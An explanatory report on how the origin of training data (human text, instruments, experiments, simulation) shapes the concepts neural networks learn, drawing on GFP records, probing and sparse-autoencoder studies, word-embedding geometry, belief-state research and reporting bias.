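# How the source of training data shapes the concepts neural networks learn about the world

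## What are a network's concepts, and where does its training data come from?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, engineers feed it records, such as sentences, photographs or protein sequences, and gradually adjust the weights so that its predictions about those records improve. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues observe that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. What it learns depends partly on the records, which may have been written by people, captured by instruments or generated by computer programs. This report examines how much the origin of the records affects the concepts the network learns.

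### One protein, four records

Green fluorescent protein (GFP) makes the rim of the Pacific jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* glow green. Like every protein, it is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 types, and the chain folds into a particular shape. Biologists have recorded this molecule in several ways that have surprisingly little in common.

The oldest record of GFP is a sentence in a footnote to *Extraction, purification and properties of Aequorin* (Shimomura, Johnson and Saiga, 1962), a paper about another jellyfish protein. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *How the Jellyfish's Green Light Revolutionised Bioscience* (2008), the footnote described GFP as slightly greenish in sunlight, yellowish under a light bulb and fluorescent green in ultraviolet light. The researchers recorded what they could see and thought worth writing down. The later summary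 on RCSB PDB's *Green fluorescent protein* page adds a purpose, which is to turn aequorin's blue light into green. Neither description gives the molecule's composition or shape.

Liberum Bio's *GFP* page prints the protein's full amino-acid sequence, a string of 238 letters, one per amino acid, beginning MSKGEELFTG. The string gives the complete order of the chain but contains nothing about colour. Letters 65 to 67 are S, Y and G, for serine, tyrosine and glycine. These three amino acids form the group that emits the light, but nothing in the string distinguishes them from the other 235.

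A solved structure gives the positions of the atoms in space. The structure in IBDC's database entry *Green Fluorescent Protein from Aequorea victoria* (1996) has a resolution of 1.9 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It shows eleven strands forming a barrel around a central helix. The barrel is about 42 ångströms long and 24 wide, according to *Barrel Shape and Chromophore Rigidity Predict Fluorescent-Protein Photophysics*. The light-emitting group sits in the middle, where the barrel shields it from water that would otherwise drain its energy, as PDB-101's *Molecule of the Month* explains. The structure therefore partly explains the glow, but the light-emitting group takes an hour or so to form after the chain folds, and the coordinates contain only the end product.

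Another record is a table of the measured effects of mutations, or changes to the chain. Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, analysed the brightness of 51,715 GFP variants from an earlier experiment, with an average of about four amino acids changed in each. They measured three related proteins in a similar way, by copying the gene with random errors, putting the copies into bacteria, sorting the bacteria by how green they glowed, and identifying which variant each one carried. Unlike the other three records, the table shows what happens when the molecule is different. At about four changes, half of the GFP variants no longer glowed. But the table records only brightness, measured in bacteria, and it covers a tiny fraction of the 20²⁵⁰ possible sequences for a protein of roughly this length.

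A gene is a stretch of DNA that generally describes one protein. To make that protein, a cell copies the gene into a related molecule, RNA, and builds the protein from the copy. Gene expression means whether a cell is using a gene, and how much. All human cells contain the insulin gene, but only certain cells in the pancreas switch it on, so two cells with the same genes can express them very differently.

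Species also share proteins by descent. Another jellyfish of the same genus has a fluorescent protein that matches GFP at 82% of its positions, while one from a small crustacean matches at only 18% and still glows green. Mutations tend to do damage at positions that stay the same across species. In GFP, the measured effects of mutations correlate with how conserved each position is, according to the review *How far can you go?*. Comparing natural sequences therefore provides some of the same information as the mutation table, without mutation experiments.

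### Representations and concepts

A network turns each input into a pattern of numbers, called a *representation*, and each layer computes a new representation from the last. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) describes representations as transformed versions of the input that capture information useful for later tasks. A network that takes in protein sequences might hold 238 lists of numbers for GFP, one for each position in the sequence. Averaging them gives a single list, or vector, for the whole protein. A representation that consists of one vector is called an *embedding*, and researchers use embeddings for words, genes and images as well as proteins. Two embeddings are close when their numbers are similar, and regularities in the training data turn into distances between embeddings.

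A *concept* is a distinction that a network represents and uses to make predictions. For example, Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues found that changing an amino acid buried inside the barrel generally does more harm than changing one on the surface. The mutation table has no column for "buried", but a network trained to predict brightness from it would predict better if it treated buried and exposed positions differently. If it learned to do so, it would have a concept that was not labelled in its data. Barez and colleagues define the term a little more loosely, as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge". Their example is the financial sense of "bank", which stays the same across sentences even though the word can also mean a riverside. They add that a concept need not correspond to anything people have a name for.

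One of the two common tools for finding concepts is the *probe*, a small model trained to predict a given property from a network's representations. To look for "buried", a researcher would take the vectors for many positions in proteins of known structure, label each position buried or exposed, fit a simple classifier to some of them and test it on the rest. The researcher has to think of the property beforehand.

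A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such list. It splits a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In symbols, it approximates a representation h as Dz, where the columns of D are learned directions and z holds the strength of each. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises errors in rebuilding h, and the right-hand term, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of z to zero. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a feature most strongly and give it a name. If one feature were active mainly at positions facing the inside of a barrel, they might call it "barrel interior". The name is a guess, and the tool is temperamental: in a poorly tuned sparse autoencoder, Barez and colleagues note, 10 to 50% of the features may almost never activate.

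### Information that is present and information that a network uses

A successful probe shows that a property is *decodable*, meaning that a simple model can extract it from the network. The network's later computation may still not depend on that property, because many properties are correlated in data and a network can carry information that has no effect on its output.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) uses a simple counting task to study both what can be decoded from a network and what affects its answers. Huang and Chang trained an image network to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, until it made no errors. The network divides an image into patches and carries a vector for each patch from layer to layer, plus a summary vector from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang fitted probes for the count at each layer. They also ran a causal test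 called activation patching, in which they took a vector from a run on an image with two shapes, pasted it into the same place in a run on an image with one shape, and checked whether the answer changed from one to two.

The probes and the causal test disagreed. In the middle layers, probes could read the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy, yet pasting in that vector did not change the answer. In the same layers, probes could read little from the vectors for patches containing shapes, but pasting one in flipped the answer. This was one network on toy images, so it doesn't show how often the mismatch occurs in large models. It does show that being able to read the count from a vector doesn't imply that the vector affects the answer, or the reverse.

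*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap. The study split a model's representations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Many features that the probe relied on had little effect on the model's behaviour, though a smaller set influenced both the probe and the behaviour. A failed probe also doesn't prove that information is absent, since it may be there in a form too complicated for the probe. Signal strength is also a poor guide to a feature's importance. According to *Representation Biases*, networks represent some features more strongly than others because they are simpler or more common in the data.

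Without an untrained network for comparison, a high probe score is weak evidence that a network learned anything from a data source. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) describes probes on networks that process signals from nuclear-physics detectors. Simple probes did well even on untrained networks with random weights. In all 16 combinations of network design and task, probing an untrained network improved on guessing the most common answer by more than training then improved the result, so a probe can succeed largely because of the network's design.

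### Where records come from

A *data source* is the process that produced the training records. Five kinds cover most of what networks learn from.

| Data source | What produces the records | Example | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | People writing | The footnote on GFP | What is worth writing down |
| Passive observation | Instruments recording things as they are | Photographs, natural protein sequences | The instrument and the specimens |
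| Experiment | People changing something and measuring the result | Brightness of mutated GFPs | What to change and what to measure |
| Simulation | A program computing a modelled world | Computer-rendered images | The rules and settings of the model |
| Self-play | A program playing a game against itself | Records of Go games | The game and its rules |

Observation and experiment are the easiest pair to confuse, because instruments record the data in both. An experiment involves an *intervention*, which means the experimenter sets a variable instead of taking whatever value occurs. For GFP, this changes which cases appear in the data. Natural sequences come from organisms that lived long enough to reproduce, so they seldom include broken proteins. *Empirical validation of ProteinMPNN's efficiency in enhancing protein fitness* notes that more than 75% of the variants in the mutation experiment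 were dimmer than the natural protein. A network trained on the table therefore has thousands of failures to learn from, while one trained on natural sequences has to infer failure from what is missing.

The last column of the table has no empty cells. Even measurements reflect people's choices, as GFP's structures show. The 1996 entry is an engineered version of the jellyfish's protein, with threonine at position 65, a swapped amino acid at position 80, and selenium in place of some of its sulphur. SWISS-MODEL's *P42212 (GFP_AEQVI) Aequorea victoria* page lists 197 experimental structures for GFP. Most are of engineered variants, and many exist because someone had attached GFP to another protein they wanted to study. A network trained on such a collection learns from what laboratories found useful.

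Labels are also a matter of choice. Two groups deposited GFP structures in August 1996 with the atoms in essentially the same places, but according to OpenMOPAC's *Notes on Green fluorescent protein (1EMA)*, one file labels amino acids 65 to 67 as a single light-emitting unit and the other lists them as ordinary serine, tyrosine and glycine. The choice is larger with photographs, because a camera supplies the picture and people usually supply the categories, so one dataset mixes two sources. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) takes advantage of this by training networks on the same images with labels from five origins and at six levels of coarseness. This design can change the human part of the data without changing the images.

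### What the source is not

Several other things vary along with the source and can be mistaken for it. *Modality* is the kind of signal, such as text or images. A photograph and a rendered picture have the same modality but different sources. *Format* is how the records are laid out. The sentence about GFP and the sequence of GFP are both strings of letters, so the same network design could train on either. The *training objective* is the task the weights are adjusted to perform, such as predicting a hidden letter. The same source can be used for many objectives.

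*Architecture*, the design of the network, and *scale*, the amount of data and computation, also interact. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares image networks by how well their representations match activity in the brain. With little training, the design mattered a lot, and a network modelled on the visual system did well while the now-standard transformers lagged. With more training, the gap narrowed, and transformers could come out ahead. The result of comparing two data sources at small scale may therefore depend on which architecture the researchers used.

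Different datasets can also come from the same source. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares seven image networks that share an architecture and objective but were trained on different datasets. The choice of dataset made little difference to the extent to which each network's dimensions of representation recurred in other networks. But all seven datasets contain captioned pictures, mostly gathered from the web, so the comparison varied only the sample from that source. Even a change of sample can affect a finer measure. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a single rotation maps one network's representations onto another's better when both were trained on what is probably the same data, despite different architectures, than when the data differ.

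Experiments that change the instrument used to collect training data tend to change something else too. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) describes training the same two architectures on everyday photographs, chest X-rays, chest CT scans or retina scans and testing them on medical tasks. Training on images close to the target task helped, while training on less relevant medical images could give worse results than training on photographs. However, the photograph collection was larger, so dataset size varied along with source, and the study measured task accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about concepts. Simulation allows tighter control. One project in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* abstracts trains a single standard architecture on many "data diets" drawn from one rendering engine.

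Comparisons between data sources also need a control for chance. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) sorts pairs of networks by how their training differed. In its mildest category, the two networks differ only in their random starting weights. Any effect of the data source has to exceed the difference between such networks.

Suppose two networks have the same architecture, objective, modality, format and scale, but are trained on records of the same part of the world that different processes produced. The question is which distinctions one network draws and uses that the other does not. Some researchers expect fewer such differences as networks grow, because they think all sources eventually lead to the same representation. In practice nobody can hold everything else fixed. A table of brightness values and a collection of papers on jellyfish, for example, will never match in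 format or size. For such pairs, the best available evidence comes from several comparisons, each with a different flaw.

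## How do patterns in the data become structure inside the network?

Many networks learn by prediction. A language model, for example, takes in the start of a text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a large collection of records, the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the records. Training therefore pushes the network towards the distribution of the records, and the world affects that distribution only through the process that makes them:

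p(record) = Σ p(state) × p(record | state)

The sum runs over possible states of the world, where p(state) is how often the process encounters a state and p(record | state) is how likely it is to produce the record from that state. The data source can affect both terms. Broken proteins are rare among natural sequences because their p(state) is small. Two people watching the same jellyfish may write different sentences because p(record | state) differs between them.

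If two states give every possible record the same probability, a network that merges them predicts just as well as one that keeps them apart, so training gives the network no signal to distinguish them. For example, green fluorescent protein (GFP) has the same amino-acid sequence before and after its light-emitting group forms, so training only on sequences does not teach a network to tell a new, dark molecule from a glowing one. Training does provide a signal for learning the habits of the people who make the records if those habits change the records, even when they have nothing to do with what the records describe.

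### From word counts to a circle of months

The formula leaves open how a network arranges the distinctions it learns. For word embeddings, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the arrangement from counts of how often words appear near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i and P_ij the frequency of words i and j as a nearby pair. If the two words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* has one row and one column per word and measures the departure from that value:

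M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry of M* is zero if a pair co-occurs as often as chance predicts, positive if it co-occurs more often, and negative if less often. A pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance predicts gets 1. An older measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j) and gives the same pair 1.10. The two measures are close unless a pair co-occurs far more or far less often than chance predicts, but M* always lies between −2 and 2, which makes it easier to approximate.

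The embedding program word2vec gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors as it reads. To a good approximation, it is looking for vectors whose inner products reproduce M*. (The inner product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding up.) There are far fewer dimensions than words, so the fit can't be exact, and the best one uses the leading eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector here is a pattern with one value per word, which the matrix multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If column μ of Φ holds the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_μ, the coordinates of word i are

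w_iμ = Φ_iμ √|λ_μ|

Each dimension of the embedding is one pattern across the vocabulary. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps the 1,000 strongest patterns and loses the rest.

In English Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. April and May have about the same value as October and November. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both months along by the same amount changes nothing. Each row of the matrix is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves. The slowest wave completes one cycle a year and comes as a pair with equal eigenvalues:

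cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), for month m

Plotting these two coordinates against each other gives a circle with the months in order. Co-occurrence falls off smoothly as months get farther apart, so faster waves have smaller eigenvalues. The twice-yearly wave therefore only bends the circle into a saddle.

Years don't wrap around, so the same calculation puts them on an open curve, with ripples from the faster waves. This closely matches real embeddings, except that the real curve has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they break the symmetry. The theory also helps explain why simple probes can decode maps and timelines from language models.

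### Four seasons

With a vocabulary of only the four seasons, the calculation is small enough to do by hand. In this invented example, M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for adjacent seasons (which appear together about 1.7 times as often as chance) and 0.2 for opposite seasons (about 1.2 times). One of the four eigenvectors separates winter from summer, with 1 for winter, −1 for summer and 0 for spring and autumn. Multiplying the winter row of M* by this eigenvector gives its eigenvalue, 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8.

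| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | What the pattern separates | Eigenvalue if opposites have 0.2 | Eigenvalue if opposites have 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | Winter from summer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | Spring from autumn | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | Winter and summer from spring and autumn | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The constant pattern gives every season the same value, so it doesn't distinguish between them. With opposite seasons at 0.2, the next two patterns dominate, and together they place the seasons at the corners of a square in calendar order, forming the ring.

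If the seasons stay the same but writers keep contrasting summer with winter, as in "hot summers and cold winters", the value for opposites could rise to 0.6. The strongest distinction would then be between summer and winter on one side and spring and autumn on the other. This happens once opposite seasons co-occur more often than adjacent ones. The distance between the vectors for summer and winter would fall from 1.26 to 0.89, while winter and spring would stay 1 apart. An embedding with room for only one pattern besides the constant would put summer and winter at the same point.

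### How many words a distortion has to reach

The four-word example exaggerates how easily a writing habit can rearrange a representation, because a real vocabulary contains many other seasonal words. Karkada and colleagues tested how much the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months. They set every matrix entry for a pair of months to the value for unrelated words. They describe this as removing all sentences that mention two months, but doing that would also have changed how often the months co-occur with other words. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

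The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". When Karkada and colleagues cut the vocabulary down to the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs blanked out, the circle appeared again. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. This fits the mathematics. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows with the number of seasonal words, while blanking out the month pairs changes only 144 entries, so it has little effect in a large vocabulary.

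By the same reasoning, a few stock phrases contrasting summer and winter would leave the ring of seasons in place. Writers would have to make that contrast across much of the seasonal vocabulary to displace it, mentioning snow near beaches and skiing near swimming. Systematic writing habits can therefore distort a representation more than gaps in what people mention, at least when many other words depend on the same underlying variable.

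Other patterns of co-occurrence produce other shapes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) applies a similar analysis to yes/no attributes such as gender, and derives the parallelograms behind the well-known sum "king − man + woman = queen". Nava and Wyart (2026) study nested categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They find that words co-occur more often when they are closer together in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. It follows that the leading eigenvectors separate broad categories before narrow ones: plants from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. A smaller embedding should therefore lose the finer categories first.

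### Do large language models follow the counts?

A language model predicts the next token from an ordered context, through many layers, and never receives a table of word pairs. To see whether the same shapes appear in such a model, Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took its representation of the last token. The months again lay on a circle and the years on an open curve.

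One difference is that "May" is out of place in word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, given the full prompt, that distortion fades from layer to layer as the context determines which meaning applies. Another is that years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar representations because Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, not because of history or what people write about it.

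Similar shapes are fairly weak evidence that co-occurrence counts drive the computation in a deep network. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) tried to predict how the average representation of each token changes from layer to layer. It replaced attention, the mechanism by which a transformer brings in information from earlier tokens, with simpler substitutes. Running each token through the network with no context gave predictions with a cosine similarity to the true averages of 0.80 in GPT-2 and 0.69 in Gemma 2, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction. Using co-occurrence counts in place of attention raised these scores only a little, to 0.83 and 0.72, while using averages of the models' own attention raised them to 0.91 and 0.83. The paper nonetheless concludes that co-occurrence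 reproduces much of the effect of attention.

Pair counts explain more about the beginning of training than about later stages. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) finds that simple corpus statistics approximate a transformer's early weights. Adler and colleagues took Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from throughout training, and replaced the attention for common tokens with averages that ignore word order. For roughly the first hundred steps this made almost no difference to the loss, although the models were already learning fast. Soon afterward the models began to depend on the particular context, and this happened after the same amount of text whether they had 160 million or 12 billion weights. At the end of training the larger models predicted better, but with the averages put in, all the models did about equally badly, so the larger models' advantage lay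 in the part of the computation that pair counts leave out.

### Tracking a hidden process

A theory of *belief states* addresses context directly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked with hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One example repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit, and its hidden state is the position in the cycle.

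Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each position a probability of one third. If the first digit is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit that happened to be 1. If the next digit is also a 1, the reader can be certain that it was the random one, and that a 0 comes next. The reader's probabilities at any moment are a belief state. If the row vector η holds them, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, then the belief after seeing x is

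η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to one. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Plotting the points for all possible sequences gives the belief-state geometry, as *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) defines it.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only on strings of the letters A, B and C, generated by a three-state process. The correct beliefs about which state the process is in, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. A linear probe that mapped the network's 64-number representations to these beliefs reproduced the fractal. To check that the probe wasn't creating the pattern by itself, the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, and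 the probe's output collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Another process in the same study has structure that pair counts miss. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. No pair of symbols is correlated, so a matrix like M* would contain nothing to learn from, even though the first two bits together determine the third. The transformer still learned the rule. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while differences in the prediction for the next symbol explained only 31%. The network represented contexts differently even when they implied the same prediction for the next symbol, as long as they implied different predictions for later ones. This makes sense for a next-symbol predictor, since it may need the information that distinguishes those contexts when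 it predicts the later symbols.

Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same data, so the theory doesn't imply that a network finds the true one. Shai and colleagues expect it to represent the smallest process that generates the data, but even that depends on the network's inductive bias. One hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task without representing the beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of symbols and found a clear bias toward separate beliefs about each process. A joint belief about all five needs 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only ten, and the transformers ended up using about ten. When the processes weren't quite independent, the transformers still began with separate beliefs, which made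 them somewhat less accurate.

### The writer is part of the process

For text, the hidden process includes the writer. A sentence depends on the world and on what its author believes, wants and tends to say, so a "state" in the formula for p(record) has to cover both. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its articles come from authors who believe one set of statements, a third from authors who believe another, and a third from authors who believe everything in both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. After five statements, a linear probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. Starting the network from the average representation for one type made it produce that type's statements 89% of the time, so the information also affected its output.

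Current models can even name individual authors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) describes a test on 34 recent papers about language processing. The language model Opus 5.5 named one of a paper's authors in 76% of cases when given the main text, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 12% when given five keywords. Some of the gain from the main text may come from its extra content, so the result is only partly evidence about style.

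*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested whether structure in a writer's hidden state can end up in a network's concepts, using a language model as the writer. While the model wrote ordinary-looking text, a program nudged its internal representations towards one of eight unrelated features. After about 20 tokens on average, the program switched to a neighbouring feature on a ring that existed only in the program. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on 400,000 of these documents and computed its average representation for each feature.

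The averages contained a circle with the eight features in the order of the ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best. The true order did not stand out in networks trained on text without the nudging, or on text in which the program switched between features at random. Jerpelea used only the part of each document before the first switch, because lingering traces of the previous feature could otherwise have produced a ring. The circle accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages and was not the most prominent pattern. Still, the experiment demonstrated the effect described in the seasons example, in which a habit of the writer leads the network to relate features that are otherwise unrelated.

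### Where the theory runs out

Neither theory yet explains a large language model. Karkada and colleagues' exact results are for word embeddings, and even there the predictions match the waves' relative sizes but not their absolute sizes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) finds clusters and cycles in small networks that compress lists of the words in internet texts, so the shapes don't depend on one training method. But those networks, like the word embedding models, ignore word order.

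Belief states have the opposite problem, because the clean results come from processes that researchers wrote themselves, with a handful of hidden states. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gets around this by giving Meta's language model Llama 3.2 a long series of random numbers. The model's predictions come to match the distribution the numbers are drawn from, and they adapt when the distribution's average jumps from 300 to 700. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched a larger Gemma model for beliefs about ordinary text and found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, the position within the supposed belief triangle (or its counterpart for four states) predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three random comparison groups passed the same test. Steering the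 model's output with the candidates mostly worked no better than steering it with the random groups. The labels that Levinson's procedure gave the 13 candidates all described the writing, such as its formality, grammatical role, or use of first or third person, rather than its subject matter.

The more basic difficulty, as Shai and colleagues point out, is that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a network has, so the network must compress it. In word embeddings, this compression discards the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues. There is no such rule yet for deep networks, so nobody can calculate from a collection of text which distinctions a model will keep.

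## When does human text preserve the structure of the world, and when does it distort it?

To test how much of the world's structure text preserves, researchers need subjects that people have both written about and measured. They have compared language models with the coordinates of places, the positions of colours in colour space, and the periodic table of the elements, and at first sight the models match all three very well.

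### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and works through Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained only on text. They fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the representation of each name's last token. The world dataset has 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, measured on names not used to fit the probes.

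| What the probe predicts | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The larger model did better on every dataset and improved most on the two hardest, headlines and New York. Few people write about New York's Borden Avenue Bridge, so its location is hard to learn from text.

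But a probe can score well even if the network has no map. Suppose the network recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn the countries' coordinates during fitting and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving out whole countries during fitting. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to get the direction of the missing country right but not its exact position. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned some geography of its own, which the probe has to convert into human coordinates.

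Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the test using word embeddings from word2vec and similar programs instead of a language model, averaging the embeddings of the words in each name. These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Embeddings of whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, reached about 0.8 on both. The smallest Llama 2 still located places more precisely, with half of its predictions falling within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article embeddings.

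Knowing only the country would give an R² of about 0.96, so even the best score in the table could reflect knowledge of countries alone. Within countries, the Llama predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23. There is some finer structure, since after Barenholtz removed everything that a linear probe could predict from the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries with correlations of about 0.55. But when a whole continent was left out of the fitting, every probe did worse than guessing that continent's average location.

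Barenholtz also looked for which words the signal comes from. The vectors of places farther east are closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while places farther west are closer to the names of American universities. Southern places are closer to "dengue". Dengue does depend on latitude, but some of the longitude signal a probe picks up comes from writers' habits, such as spelling, that happen to correlate with location.

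Giving models explicit locations seems to help them learn finer geography. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of models tuned on location descriptions, includes a test on Los Angeles in which probes recovered coordinates more accurately from models that had received explicit locations. A version that received locations as continuous codes did as well as, or better than, one that received written coordinates.

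### Colours, tastes and materials

Colour scientists use a coordinate system called CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) was an early comparison of language models with CIELAB. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), such work showed that text-only models encode aspects of CIELAB, and later studies found the same in other models.

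More recent results are weaker. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested six models, five of them trained only on text, with colour descriptions in up to ten languages. On a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, the match with CIELAB ranged from 0 to 0.2, and the match between languages ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. Yet at the layers that best matched CIELAB, a probe classified colours with 96.7% accuracy. The models keep the colour categories that people name but lose much of the geometry of shades. Part of the low score may come from the descriptions, since a name like "petite amie" (girlfriend) doesn't tell a reader which shade it describes.

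Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found a colour wheel, an arc of musical pitches, and maps of tastes and emotions that resemble people's similarity judgements in the middle layers of several open models. But their prompts identified colours by web codes such as #9B081A, which state the amounts of red, green and blue, and tones by frequency in hertz, so the input already contained measurements. The prompts identified tastes only by name, such as quinine. For tastes, the overall layout matched people's judgements well, but the similarities between individual pairs matched less closely.

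The clearest example of text preserving the world's structure comes from chemistry. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained word2vec on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. Word2vec treats a formula as an arbitrary string, yet the five formulas with vectors closest to that of LiCoO₂, a material used in lithium-ion batteries, were all for materials used in the same way. When plotted in two dimensions, the vectors for the elements reflected their places in the periodic table. Singh and Chopra cite later work that found the elements arranged in a three-dimensional spiral inside large language models.

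Tshitoyan and colleagues then used the embeddings to predict new thermoelectrics, materials that turn temperature differences into electricity. They ranked materials by closeness to the word "thermoelectric" and kept only those that no abstract had linked to the subject. The ten highest-ranked had a computed power factor, one measure of thermoelectric quality, 3.6 times the average for such candidates. For each year from 2001 to 2018, the researchers also trained separate embeddings on abstracts published before that year. On average, the top 50 predictions were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years.

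The eightfold figure reflects both the materials' physical properties and chemists' research habits, because chemists may choose a material for its resemblance to ones they already study. Two of the top five predictions from the pre-2009 abstracts remained unstudied, and both contain expensive or toxic elements. The computed power factors are better evidence because they don't depend on what anyone chose to study next. Abstracts are also unusually favourable training text, because they include properties and uses that novels rarely mention.

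### The obvious goes unsaid

Most writing is meant to tell readers something they don't already know. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) that "murdered" occurs several times as often in web text as "breathed". This gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called *reporting bias*.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 80% of bananas are yellow and 20% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 10% of the green ones. For every 1,000 bananas that come up in text:

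| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 800 | 200 |
| Chance that the writer mentions the colour | 1% | 10% |
| Colour mentions | 8 | 20 |
| Share of colour mentions | 29% | 71% |

A network that matched these frequencies would put yellow at 29%. The real ratio of yellow to green is 4 to 1, but the mention rate for yellow is one-tenth that for green, so the ratio in the text is 0.4 to 1. More text of the same kind would only bring the network's estimate closer to 29%.

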